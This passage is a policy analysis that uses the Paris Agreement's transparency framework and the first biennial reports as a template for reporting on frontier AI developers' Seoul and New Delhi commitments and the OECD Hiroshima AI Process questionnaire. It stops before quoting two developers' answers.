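# The Paris Agreement's transparency framework as a template for reporting on AI commitments

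## How countries report on self-set climate targets, and what AI companies have promised

The Paris Agreement is a climate treaty that governments adopted in December 2015. Its Parties are the states that have joined it and the European Union. Each Party writes its own climate target and plan, known as its nationally determined contribution (NDC). No other government has to approve the target, and missing it does not in itself break the treaty. However, Parties must report on their emissions and progress in formats they have all agreed on, and must then accept a review by experts and questions from other governments.

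Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also write their own promises. They make some jointly at international summits and others in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which severe risks a developer tests for, what level of risk it will not accept, and what it will do if risk reaches that level. The developer chooses the level, much as a Party to the Paris Agreement chooses its target. Who should receive reports, what form they should take, and who may check them are far less settled for AI than for climate.

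### From binding targets to binding reports

The climate regime worked differently before the Paris Agreement. Under the agreement's parent treaty, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, countries sent in national reports every four years, with lighter demands on developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol, negotiated in 1997 and in force from 2005, added legally binding emission targets, but only for developed countries. Those targets covered nearly the same gases and sectors and used nearly the same base year, so anyone could compare them. Expert teams reviewed developed countries' reports and could refer problems to a compliance body with an enforcement branch. The Protocol added no reporting requirements for developing countries.

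By the mid-2000s, developed countries wanted developing countries to take on targets too, and to let outsiders verify them. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 introduced voluntary pledges for all countries. A year later, the Cancun Agreements added reports every two years, with separate tracks for developed and developing countries. Developed countries faced a technical review and then an assessment by other governments. Developing countries faced a gentler version, which was to be "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty". The Paris rules use nearly the same phrase for all countries, so the process is now less strict for developed countries than it was under Cancun.

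Talks on a new treaty then stalled over who should set the targets. The European Union wanted mandatory targets, but in 2013 the United States backed voluntary ones that each country would set for itself. Brazil, speaking for the G77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, wanted developed countries' commitments set from the top down, while Ethiopia asked for a bottom-up approach to its own commitments. The bloc also wanted a common base year to make pledges comparable, but the United States said this would not work for it. The least developed countries, the African Group and a coalition of Caribbean states proposed assessing whether developed countries' targets were adequate. Japan and others opposed this.

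New Zealand brokered a hybrid compromise. Each country would choose its own voluntary target, and all would report what they had done under strong rules negotiated together. South Africa warned that "transparency is no substitute for legal force", and Brazil argued that it was no substitute for accountability either. The EU also wanted a compliance system that would hold governments to account. Countries adopted the hybrid anyway, with only a weak compliance system.

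The Paris Agreement lets each Party choose its base year, its end year, and the gases and sectors it counts, as well as its headline number. Parties must disclose these choices in growing detail, but disclosure does not make two targets comparable when one country measures from 1990 and another from 2005. The new reporting duties were a large step up for developing countries, while developed countries mostly went on doing what they already did. Governments in both groups feared that a rigorous international review would take away their new freedom to choose their own targets, so they wrote limits on the reviewers into the rules.

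### One turn of the cycle

Article 13 of the Paris Agreement set up the enhanced transparency framework, a system of reports, expert review and peer questions. Governments adopted the detailed reporting rules (formally the modalities, procedures and guidelines, decision 18/CMA.1) in Katowice in 2018 and the standard electronic tables in Glasgow in 2021. *The Enhanced Transparency Framework*, a discussion paper from the American climate policy institute C2ES, describes reporting and review as binding legal obligations. The rules allow developing countries that need flexibility to report less, or later, on listed points.

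A hypothetical country has pledged to cut its 2030 emissions to 30 per cent below their 2010 level. Every two years it files a biennial transparency report. The first was due on 31 December 2024, though small island states and the least developed countries may file when they choose. The report includes an inventory of the country's greenhouse gases, compiled using the methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. It also names and updates the indicator the country uses to track its pledge, in this case emissions relative to 2010. A developed country also reports the money, technology and training it has provided to poorer ones. The result is a dated statement of where the country stands against its own target, with the figures in the same tables that other countries use.

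A team of experts from several countries then checks the report against the reporting rules, in what is called the technical expert review. The team produces a review report listing things to fix, with a recommendation where the country has fallen short on a mandatory requirement (a "shall" in the rules) and an encouragement where it has fallen short on a non-mandatory one. For example, the team may write that the country left a gas out of its inventory or did not explain a method. According to C2ES, reviewers may not make political judgements, assess whether an NDC or a domestic policy is adequate (for example, by writing that 30 per cent is too little), or comment on a developing country's decision to use flexibility.

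Other governments then question the country in a step officially called the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress. They send written questions, which the country answers. The country then gives a presentation at a UN climate meeting and takes more questions in the room. Observers may attend, but only Parties may ask questions.

If a country never submits its report, the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee (the compliance committee) follows up with the country but cannot punish it. Every five years, the global stocktake assesses all countries' collective progress, which is meant to inform the next round of NDCs. The second stocktake runs from 2026 to 2028.

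No official body in this cycle finds that a particular country's target is too weak. The pressure to do better has to come from voters, campaigners or rival governments who use the reports, and researchers disagree about how often that happens.

### What companies promised in Seoul

AI has no treaty of this kind, but governments have held a series of summits on it. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was about the dangers of frontier AI. The United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the next one, the AI Seoul Summit, and announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, on its opening day, 21 May 2024.

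Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments. The UK government's press release of that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists nine American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI), Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory, although the organisers had approached others, according to Singer (2025) in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments in similar and sometimes identical language. Singer still sees a real difference in substance, because the Seoul text is built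 around red lines and what a company does on reaching them, while the Chinese one has more on data security and open-source models. In February 2025 Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Seoul list, bringing it to twenty (MLex, 2025).

The document itself is short. It has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, fits on a couple of pages. Most of the substance comes under the outcome on managing risk (paragraphs I to V). Companies undertake there to:

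- assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model is to them;
- explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds, including by securing the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy);
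- lay down in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold;
- keep investing in their ability to do all this.

The strongest promise is in paragraph IV, where companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. That is a major commitment for a business racing against competitors. How much it restricts a company depends on the thresholds, which each company sets for itself. The company should set them with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", explain how it chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

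The comparison with climate gets harder here. Countries count emissions in a common unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide, and by a common method, but the Seoul signatories may define a threshold by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the context of deployment or some other factor. The text does include one demanding provision, that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but it doesn't specify who would make that assessment.

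Under the outcome on accountability (paragraph VI), companies promise only internal measures. They promise to honor their own commitments, keep reviewing their governance frameworks, and assign people and resources to the task.

The remaining outcome is transparency to outsiders. Under paragraph VII, companies promise to be publicly transparent about implementation, except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company judges that balance itself. It should still share more detail with trusted actors, "as appropriate". Under paragraph VIII, it explains "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its risks, the adequacy of its safety framework and its adherence to that framework. A company that involves none of them can comply by saying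 so. Paragraph VIII does, however, allow for outsiders to judge whether a framework is adequate, while the Paris rules forbid reviewers to judge the adequacy of an NDC.

The document's only deadline was for each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Not all did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found twelve published policies when it compiled the undated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies may change their approach later if they explain why in public updates.

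Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning computer scientist, welcomed the commitments in the UK government release and added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected them to help the public judge whether each company was doing enough for safety. A similar hope lay behind the Paris hybrid, but its negotiators gave the public tables and review reports to judge by, while the Seoul signatories each decide what to publish.

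### What companies promised in New Delhi

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) traces how the AI summits' focus shifted from existential risk at Bletchley Park to the adoption of AI in developing countries by the fourth summit, which India hosted in February 2026. It notes that the declaration some ninety countries and organisations endorsed in New Delhi does not contain the word "safety".

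Companies made a separate set of pledges at the summit, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the summit, names eleven of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

One of the two pledges is to publish anonymised, aggregated insights into how people use the companies' AI systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The companies pledged to do this by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. They may release the statistics themselves or through international collaborations, according to Kumar's *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (2026). The other pledge is to improve the testing of AI systems in under-represented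 languages and cultural contexts. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) quotes the Indian ministry's description of this pledge, which leaves signatories "flexibility" in their tools and evaluation methods.

Neither pledge concerns severe risk. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of it reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was content that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments. The usage pledge is easier to check than much of the Seoul text, because it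 will be fairly obvious in Geneva whether a company has published its statistics. However, each company chooses which statistics to publish, so they may not be the informative ones.

### To whom a report is due

Neither set of pledges created a duty to report to anyone. The Seoul signatories promised transparency to the public and said they should share more detail with trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Each company can therefore decide what it sends and when. The text sets no reporting interval or common format, and it provides for no secretariat to track missing reports.

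The position is only slightly better for the New Delhi commitments. The Asia Group mentions an expectation that companies will report progress through established channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a shared questionnaire about a voluntary G7 code of conduct. No other account of the pledges includes this point. Even if it is right, the expectation falls well short of an obligation, because the questionnaire's home page, OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026), describes it as a "common, voluntary structure". CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian policy institute, calls the New Delhi commitments "pledges, not contracts".

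So companies report as they see fit. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, describes the company's practices under headings such as risk identification, external testing and economic research, and lists the commitments it considers related under each. Under economic research, for example, it cites the New Delhi commitments and six published indexes of how people use its models. This is more than an assertion of good faith, but the labels refer to whole documents and never to numbered paragraphs, so readers have to work out how the company meets paragraph IV of the Seoul text. Another signatory could use different headings, and no one is responsible for comparing the two.

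Some developers do have legal duties, but these come from legislatures. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, a Californian statute on frontier AI, and calls its older safety framework voluntary. An international body to receive reports seems a long way off, at least one with American support. Nolan reported that in New Delhi the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI.

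The Paris Agreement lets each government set its own climate target but requires it to report on its progress. AI developers have also written their own commitments, but they have no equivalent reporting requirement. Any proposal to add one should first examine the climate record and the few similar AI arrangements for evidence on whether reporting and review can make self-written commitments effective.

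## The first national transparency reports and their common tables

Parties had filed 140 first biennial transparency reports by mid-November 2026, nearly two years after the deadline for most of them. That count comes from *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from that month's climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, that governments did not adopt. It was published by the UN climate secretariat, which goes by the initials of the parent treaty, UNFCCC. The reports are a large test of whether a common format makes self-written promises easier to check. So far the format has worked well for emissions and much less well for the promises themselves.

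### What a report contains

Governments adopted the reporting rules as the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018). The rules divide a report into an emissions inventory and chapters on progress, adaptation and support. Developed and developing countries have different duties on support.

| Part of the report | Developed countries | Developing countries |
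|---|---|---|
| Emissions inventory | Mandatory | Mandatory, with flexibility |
| Progress towards the NDC | Mandatory | Mandatory, with flexibility on some points |
| Climate impacts and adaptation | Non-mandatory | Non-mandatory |
| Support provided to others | Mandatory | Non-mandatory |
| Support needed and received | Does not apply | Non-mandatory |

The inventory gives figures for each year and covers energy, industrial processes, agriculture, land use and forestry, and waste. A country may file it as a separate document.

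The progress chapter describes the country's circumstances and the ministries in charge, restates the NDC, and lists the policies meant to achieve it, with estimates of their effect. It also includes emissions projections and the indicator the country uses to track progress towards its NDC. UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025) summarises the first 101 reports, in which governments described almost 5,000 policies and actions. A quarter were recently adopted or still being planned.

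Reporting on adaptation is voluntary, yet 91 of those first reports covered it. This is only weak evidence that governments will volunteer information, because many developing countries want money for adaptation and a transparency report is a good place to make the case for it.

### How the emissions tables work

The inventory comes with a set of standard spreadsheets called the common reporting tables. The rows are categories of emission sources, such as cement production or cattle, and the columns are gases. Each row means the same thing in every country's file.

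The numbers come from methods that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in 2006. The simplest method multiplies an amount of activity by an emission factor, the quantity of gas each unit of activity releases. If a country has a million dairy cows and each gives off 100 kilograms of methane a year, the herd emits 100,000 tonnes of methane a year. Over a century, a tonne of methane warms the climate about as much as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the herd adds 2.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to the national total. Countries with better data can replace the standard factor with one measured on their own herds, or use a detailed model.

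Two countries can follow these methods using data of very different quality. If a farm census misses half the cows, the table will look tidy but contain a wrong number. The common format still lets readers find the number, see how the country calculated it and compare it with another country's.

It also makes missing numbers visible. A country may not leave a cell blank when it has no figure. It must enter a notation key, a short code that gives the reason:

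- "NO" (not occurring) means that the activity does not take place, for example because the country has no coal mines.
- "NE" (not estimated) means that there may well be emissions but the country has not calculated them.
- "IE" (included elsewhere) means that the figure is part of another row.
- "NA" (not applicable) means that the activity takes place but does not produce the gas in question.
- "C" (confidential) means that publishing the figure would reveal protected information, such as the output of a country's only factory of some kind.
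- "FX" (flexibility) means that a developing country is using its permission to report less.

"NE" is the most useful of these to a critical reader, because a country that uses it is admitting that it has not estimated a source. The country must explain each "NE", and can justify one by the source's small size only if emissions fall below a set threshold. For most countries, that threshold is 0.05 per cent of national emissions or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower. Once a country has reported a figure for a category, it must keep reporting one for as long as the emissions continue, so it cannot quietly drop a source that has started to look bad.

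This part of the design does not depend on measuring emissions in tonnes. A form for AI developers could also require a reason for every missing answer and distinguish a test the company did not run from a result it prefers to keep confidential.

A Party can use a notation key such as "NE" (not estimated) only in a table it submits. By 15 April 2025, 109 Parties had submitted at least one part of a first report. Of these, the UNFCCC counted 98 with emissions tables, 84 with tables on progress towards the NDC and 66 with tables on support. If a whole table is missing, it is up to the expert reviewers to raise the gap.

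### From a pledge to a row in the tracking table

The tables for progress and support are called common tabular formats. In the table for tracking an NDC, unlike the emissions tables, each country chooses what the rows cover. It selects one or more indicators, which must be relevant to its NDC but can be numbers or descriptions. Examples include tonnes of emissions, emissions per unit of economic output, the share of renewable energy and hectares of new forest. For each indicator, the country enters a starting point, the latest value and the target, and compares the latest value with the starting point.

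The European Union and its 27 member states have a single joint NDC, and its wording is fairly easy to turn into a row. It commits them to a domestic cut in net greenhouse gas emissions of at least 55 per cent by 2030 compared with 1990. "Net" means after subtracting what forests and soils absorb, and "domestic" rules out credits bought abroad. The EU's indicator is its annual net emissions within the scope of the pledge. The filed table gives these in thousands of tonnes, but the row is easier to read with the 1990 level set at 100:

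| Entry in the row | EU |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Annual net emissions within the scope of the NDC |
| Starting point | 100 (1990) |
| Latest value in the first report | About 68 (2022) |
| Target | 45 or less (2030) |
| Progress | Just under a third below the starting point |

A reader can use the row to judge roughly whether the EU is on track, though the row itself includes no such judgement. Emissions fell by about 32 points in the 32 years to 2022, or one point a year. To reach the target, they have to fall by another 23 points in eight years, or nearly three points a year. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because its emissions fell faster in the later years than in the earlier ones, but it shows the kind of question an outsider can ask using the table.

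The tables let anyone outside the process work out roughly whether a government is likely to hit its target, and outsiders have begun to do so. Elliott's *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time* (2026), an analysis from the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, used the reports to check whether the largest economies were delivering on their 2030 targets, and called the results sobering. Carbon Pulse's *G20 emissions progress paints "sobering picture" for 2030 targets* (2026), a news report published the day after, gave the main finding of such an assessment, which was that most of the G20 members it covered must cut emissions faster to meet their targets and several major economies must more than double their recent pace.

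The country itself has to state whether it met the target, but only in the first report that covers the target year. Inventories run about two years behind, so for a 2030 target that report is due at the end of 2032.

### When a developing country may report less

Flexibility allows a developing country, for instance, to report emissions for the base year of its NDC and then every year from 2020, instead of a consistent annual series from 1990. It can report three main gases instead of seven, and its latest figures can be three years old instead of two. It is encouraged but not required to provide emissions projections, which are mandatory for other countries.

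The country decides for itself whether it needs any of this flexibility, but if it does, it must name the provision concerned, state briefly which capacity constraint applies, and estimate when that constraint will ease. For example, a country might write that it left out the gases used in refrigerators because its customs service does not record imports of them, and that it expects to have the data by 2028. Readers can then check the next report against that statement, though the date is only the country's own estimate.

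Of the 66 developing countries in the 2025 synthesis, 47 used at least one flexibility provision. *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), from the German government's development agency, GIZ, describes a workshop for practitioners. They mostly saw the use of flexibility as a success because it had allowed countries with little capacity to file a complete report. Some planned to work through the improvements they had listed in their first reports, including those on points where they had used flexibility.

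The first reports lack some of the information readers would most want. Only 30 Parties in the 2025 synthesis reported projections, and together they produced 31.7 per cent of global emissions in 2020. Several developing countries had used flexibility to leave projections out. For about two thirds of the world's emissions, the first reports in the synthesis gave no official forecast to compare with the 2030 targets.

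Some governments also find the flexibility provisions confusing. UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), a summary of Parties' own accounts, mentions one that wanted clear guidance so that flexibility would help rather than hinder its reporting. Another asked for a manual so that review teams would treat flexibility consistently. But one Party said it would use the results of its expert review to rely less on flexibility.

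### What the first round showed

The 101 reports in the 2025 synthesis came from countries responsible for about 75 per cent of global emissions in 2020. The secretariat could assess 79 Parties for progress towards their NDC targets, counting the EU and its members as one, and found that 50 had made initial progress. These 50 accounted for well over half of global emissions. The finding is early, because the data ended in 2022, close to the start of the period most of the targets cover.

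The finding is also modest, because each Party's progress is measured against its own target, and a country that set itself an easy target counts for as much as one that set a hard one. Most countries can therefore be making progress towards their targets while the world's emissions grow. The same synthesis found that total emissions from the 81 Parties with data for 2005, 2020 and 2021 rose by 15.6 per cent between 2005 and 2021, not counting land use and forestry.

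The secretariat published a second synthesis in October 2026, together with reports on NDCs and on adaptation plans. Sustainability Online's *Progress on climate policy 'substantially insufficient', says UNFCCC* (2026) concluded from the three that overall progress towards national targets was still far too slow. A few weeks later, Simon Stiell, the head of the secretariat, gave updated figures at COP31. The first 137 reports showed that 61 countries, which accounted for about 66 per cent of global emissions in 2020, were making progress, according to PINA's *Climate transparency shows progress but global action falls short* (2026).

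If the secretariat counted as it had the year before, the 61 were out of well under 137 targets it could assess, because the EU's 27 members filed separate reports but share one target. The rise from 50 to 61 may owe much to the larger number of reports, so it doesn't show that eleven countries greatly improved their policies in a year.

*Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025), a working paper from the forestry research organisation CIFOR-ICRAF, presents a framework for screening and scoring the reports that 105 Parties had filed by 27 February 2025. The framework scores the reports on data and governance to assess whether they effectively promote transparency. The 90 Parties that had not yet filed all belonged to the treaty group made up mostly of developing countries. The sample therefore leans towards countries with more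 money and experience, and any average score from it probably overstates the quality of reporting worldwide. The scores also measure what the reports disclose, and checking whether the figures are right requires other evidence.

### Where countries could be compared

The inventories were the clearest success. Because every country reports in carbon dioxide equivalent and uses the same categories, the secretariat could add up the figures and break them down by sector. Total emissions from the 81 Parties rose from 31.68 to 36.61 billion tonnes between 2005 and 2021, with emissions from industrial processes growing by about 51 per cent and those from agriculture by about 11 per cent. Readers can check the totals by adding up the figures in the national tables.

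Even here, flexibility left gaps in the data. The secretariat used 2005 as its reference year partly because relatively few Parties had reported emissions for 1990. It still had to leave out 24 of the 105 Parties with inventory data because they lacked figures for one or more of the years it needed, though it could include all 105 when calculating the change between 2020 and 2021.

The pledges were another matter. Three large emitters' targets for 2030 show why:

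| Party | Main 2030 pledge | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Cut net emissions by at least 55 per cent | Its emissions in 1990 |
| China | Cut carbon dioxide per unit of economic output by more than 65 per cent | Its ratio in 2005 |
| Indonesia | Cut emissions by 31.89 per cent, or 43.2 per cent with international support | A forecast of its emissions in 2030 without new policies |

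China, Indonesia and the EU can each fill in a tracking row correctly, with an indicator, a starting point, a latest value and a target, but the rows can't be ranked. China's indicator can improve while its emissions rise, as long as its economy grows faster. Indonesia's starting point is a forecast of about 2,870 million tonnes in 2030, so a cut of 31.89 per cent would still let it emit about 1,950 million tonnes, almost 50 per cent more than the roughly 1,330 million tonnes it emitted in 2010. The EU's 55 per cent is a cut from a past level, and a reader who sees the two percentages side by side might easily assume that Indonesia's is too.

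The second figure in Indonesia's pledge adds another difficulty because it depends on international support, as many developing countries' targets do. No one can say that a country missed such a target without first deciding whether the support arrived. The support tables were meant to help with this but have not settled it so far. In the 2025 synthesis, 37 Parties reported providing or mobilising support, at an average of $63.17 billion a year in 2021 and 2022. Forty-nine developing countries reported receiving $60.84 billion, and 37 reported needing about $3.4 trillion, mostly before 2030. The amounts provided and received are hard to reconcile. Developing countries pointed out that climate finance has no standard definitions, and not all of them could report what they had received.

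The secretariat had similar trouble with loss and damage, the harm from climate change that countries can no longer avoid by adapting. Some Parties reported on it, but there is no standard method for assessing it, and their approaches and levels of detail differed too much for the secretariat to produce a standardised account of trends.

A common table therefore made countries comparable where they had already agreed on what to count and how to count it. For emissions, scientists and governments had spent many years working that out before anyone designed the Paris tables. Nobody has done the equivalent for the risk thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks. A common table of thresholds might still be useful because it would put each company's chosen indicator, latest result and limit in one place. As with the NDC table, readers could probably check the entries within each row against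 each other but not compare one row with another.

Even that depends on how the pledge is worded. In most countries, according to GIZ, different experts write the NDC and the transparency report, and practitioners at its workshop wanted indicators that fitted their NDCs better. Parties told the secretariat that they lacked standard indicators and that their NDCs were weakly linked to national development plans. A few added that a government should consider what the data for an indicator will cost before choosing it. Governments can address these issues much more easily while drafting the pledge than years later, when they fill in the tables.

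### What the reports cost to prepare

Governments' accounts of preparing the first reports mostly concern staffing. Many Parties ("many" means more than 20 in the UNFCCC's summary) relied on a handful of trained experts in a central climate unit. When one left, the unit lost much of its knowledge of how to prepare the report. Many also depended heavily on international consultants for technical work, such as compiling the inventory, projecting emissions and preparing the information on progress. Consultants can produce a good report without making the ministry better able to write the next one.

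Parties also found it hard to fill in the tables and use the secretariat's reporting tools, partly because they had to work in English. They struggled to tell mandatory elements from non-mandatory ones. A group of Parties complained that the tools suited large emitters, and that fitting a small island state's data into them made extra work for already overstretched teams. The practitioners at the GIZ workshop, about 80 people from 37 countries and various organisations, likewise mentioned ambiguous wording in the rules and trouble with the new tables.

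Developing countries often received the funding for their reports late. Most of it comes from the Global Environment Facility, a multilateral fund, and many countries said that its application process was long and complicated. Late funding delayed both the report and the improvements planned for the next one. The fund pays for the reporting that the rules make mandatory. Reporting on efforts to reduce deforestation is optional, and a country that wants to do it has to use the same budget.

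The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth Countries' First Biennial Transparency Reports Review* (2026) finds that the fund provided about $14.9 million for reports by Commonwealth members, but that payments were often late and too small for the least developed countries and small island states. The review also suggests that funding alone does not explain how countries performed. Guyana was the second country in the world to file. Mauritius had only five months to prepare its report and managed through careful planning, while poor coordination between institutions caused delays in Grenada. Only Mauritius and Grenada answered the survey behind these last two examples, so they don't show how common such experiences were.

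Some scepticism about the complaints is reasonable, because the secretariat drew on ten written submissions, several from groups of developing countries asking for more funding, and on reports by governments that also stood to receive it. But practitioners at GIZ's workshop, speaking on condition that nobody would be quoted by name, gave a similar account of late funding and scarce staff. As guests of a donor country's agency, they may also have had an interest in more aid, but they had less reason to exaggerate their trouble with the tables.

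The same sources describe domestic benefits. Many Parties said that the work had improved coordination between ministries and made them better able to track their NDCs. Many developing countries published a full inventory document for the first time, and several Parties produced their first emissions projections. Some introduced legal requirements for other bodies to supply data and set up shared, reusable databases. For a government that had never compiled these figures, these benefits may matter more than any use foreign readers make of the report.

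### The second reports and the coming review of the rules

The second reports are due on 31 December 2026. UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026), the secretariat's online list of submissions, as updated on 20 May, listed only inventories and their tables, mostly from developed countries. At COP31 in November, Stiell congratulated Colombia, Türkiye and Kazakhstan on submitting their second reports.

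Governments also have to review the reporting rules by 2028. The people who prepare the reports have asked for better definitions of climate finance and clearer wording, and both would help. Governments would find it harder to agree on requiring more comparable indicators. C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026) examines how Parties could update the rules on matters such as NDC progress and finance without reopening sensitive parts of the negotiation. The choice of indicator is one of the most sensitive parts because it follows from each country's freedom to write its own target.

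## The Hiroshima AI Process reports: a shared questionnaire for AI companies

AI's nearest counterpart to the biennial transparency report is the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs for the G7. Companies answer the same questions about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Organisations filed 25 reports in 2025 and another 35 by 19 November 2026. Readers can learn a good deal about a single company from some of these reports, but will struggle to compare two companies.

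### Where the questionnaire came from

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. By the end of that year they had a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It lists eleven actions, such as identifying risks throughout a system's life, publishing its capabilities and limits, and guarding against insider threats.

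The code had no monitoring system. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to develop a way to monitor its voluntary application, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. It launched the final version on 7 February 2025, just before the AI summit in Paris. Thirteen companies had already pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025).

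The timing was good because the Seoul signatories were then publishing their safety frameworks, each in its own form. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the Canadian developer Cohere, wished policymakers luck in reconciling them. The Hiroshima process interested her because it standardised some of the questions (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*).

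### What the OECD asked, and who could answer

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, set out in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*:

| Section | Questions | Example of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | Testing before a model leaves development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | Protection of model weights |
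| Transparency reporting | 5 | Published test results and sources of training data |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Staff training and incident records |
| Content authentication | 2 | Watermarks on AI-generated content |
| Research on safety and societal risks | 4 | Investment in safety research |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Digital literacy programmes |

One question, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, had a yes/no field. The rest had open text boxes with no length limit.

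Developers and organisations that only use AI systems can both file reports if they are based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and file again every year. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that every question is answered and that the links work, but they do not assess whether the answers are true or adequate. The OECD publishes each report in full.

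The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants for failing to file for over a year, giving inaccurate information, or acting inconsistently with its report. Removal on the last two grounds is a real sanction in principle, but the rules give nobody the job of checking whether a company did what it reported.

### The first round in numbers

The fullest study of the first round is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American policy organisations. It reviews the 24 reports filed by late November 2025. Infosys, an Indian IT company, filed the twenty-fifth in December.

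Nine of the 24 organisations came from Japan and seven from the United States. Most were large, but three had fewer than ten employees. The group included Google and Microsoft, as well as telecoms operators, consultants and a South Korean preparatory school.

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with material on particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. Companies had told the OECD they were unsure whether it wanted company-wide or model-specific answers. They were also unsure whether to answer as developers or users of AI. Eight answered mainly as developers and six mainly as users.

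Several organisations marked multiple questions "not applicable". TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, did so for whole sections because it said it did not deploy advanced AI systems, even though the reports are about managing the risks of such systems. About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents, and about a third referred readers back to their own earlier answers.

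### Which Seoul signatories filed

Although the Seoul commitments do not require it, the questionnaire is the most obvious common place for their signatories to explain themselves. The OECD's register of reports, which ran to 19 November 2026, shows that most of the twenty have not used it:

| Reports filed | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| In both rounds | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| In 2025 only | Amazon |
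| In 2026 only | Cohere |
| None | 01.ai, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Naver, Nvidia, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |

Google's second report is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

Some of the fourteen absentees are not eligible to complete the questionnaire. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are based in the United Arab Emirates, which Bogen and colleagues list among 13 countries that support the Hiroshima process but whose organisations cannot complete the questionnaire. The three Chinese signatories are probably ineligible too, since China is not an OECD member. The other nine are from the United States, France and South Korea, which are all OECD members.

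Meta and Mistral AI helped to shape the questionnaire. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), an interview study from the University of Tokyo, lists both among 17 contributing organisations. By late 2025 fewer than half of the 17 had filed a report. The others may have had good reasons not to file, but they knew about the questionnaire.

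### One question and two answers

In the opening question the OECD asked how each organisation would define or "classify different types of risks related to AI, such as unreasonable risks". It goes to the heart of a safety framework, and two of the leading developers answered it on the same day, 15 April 2025:

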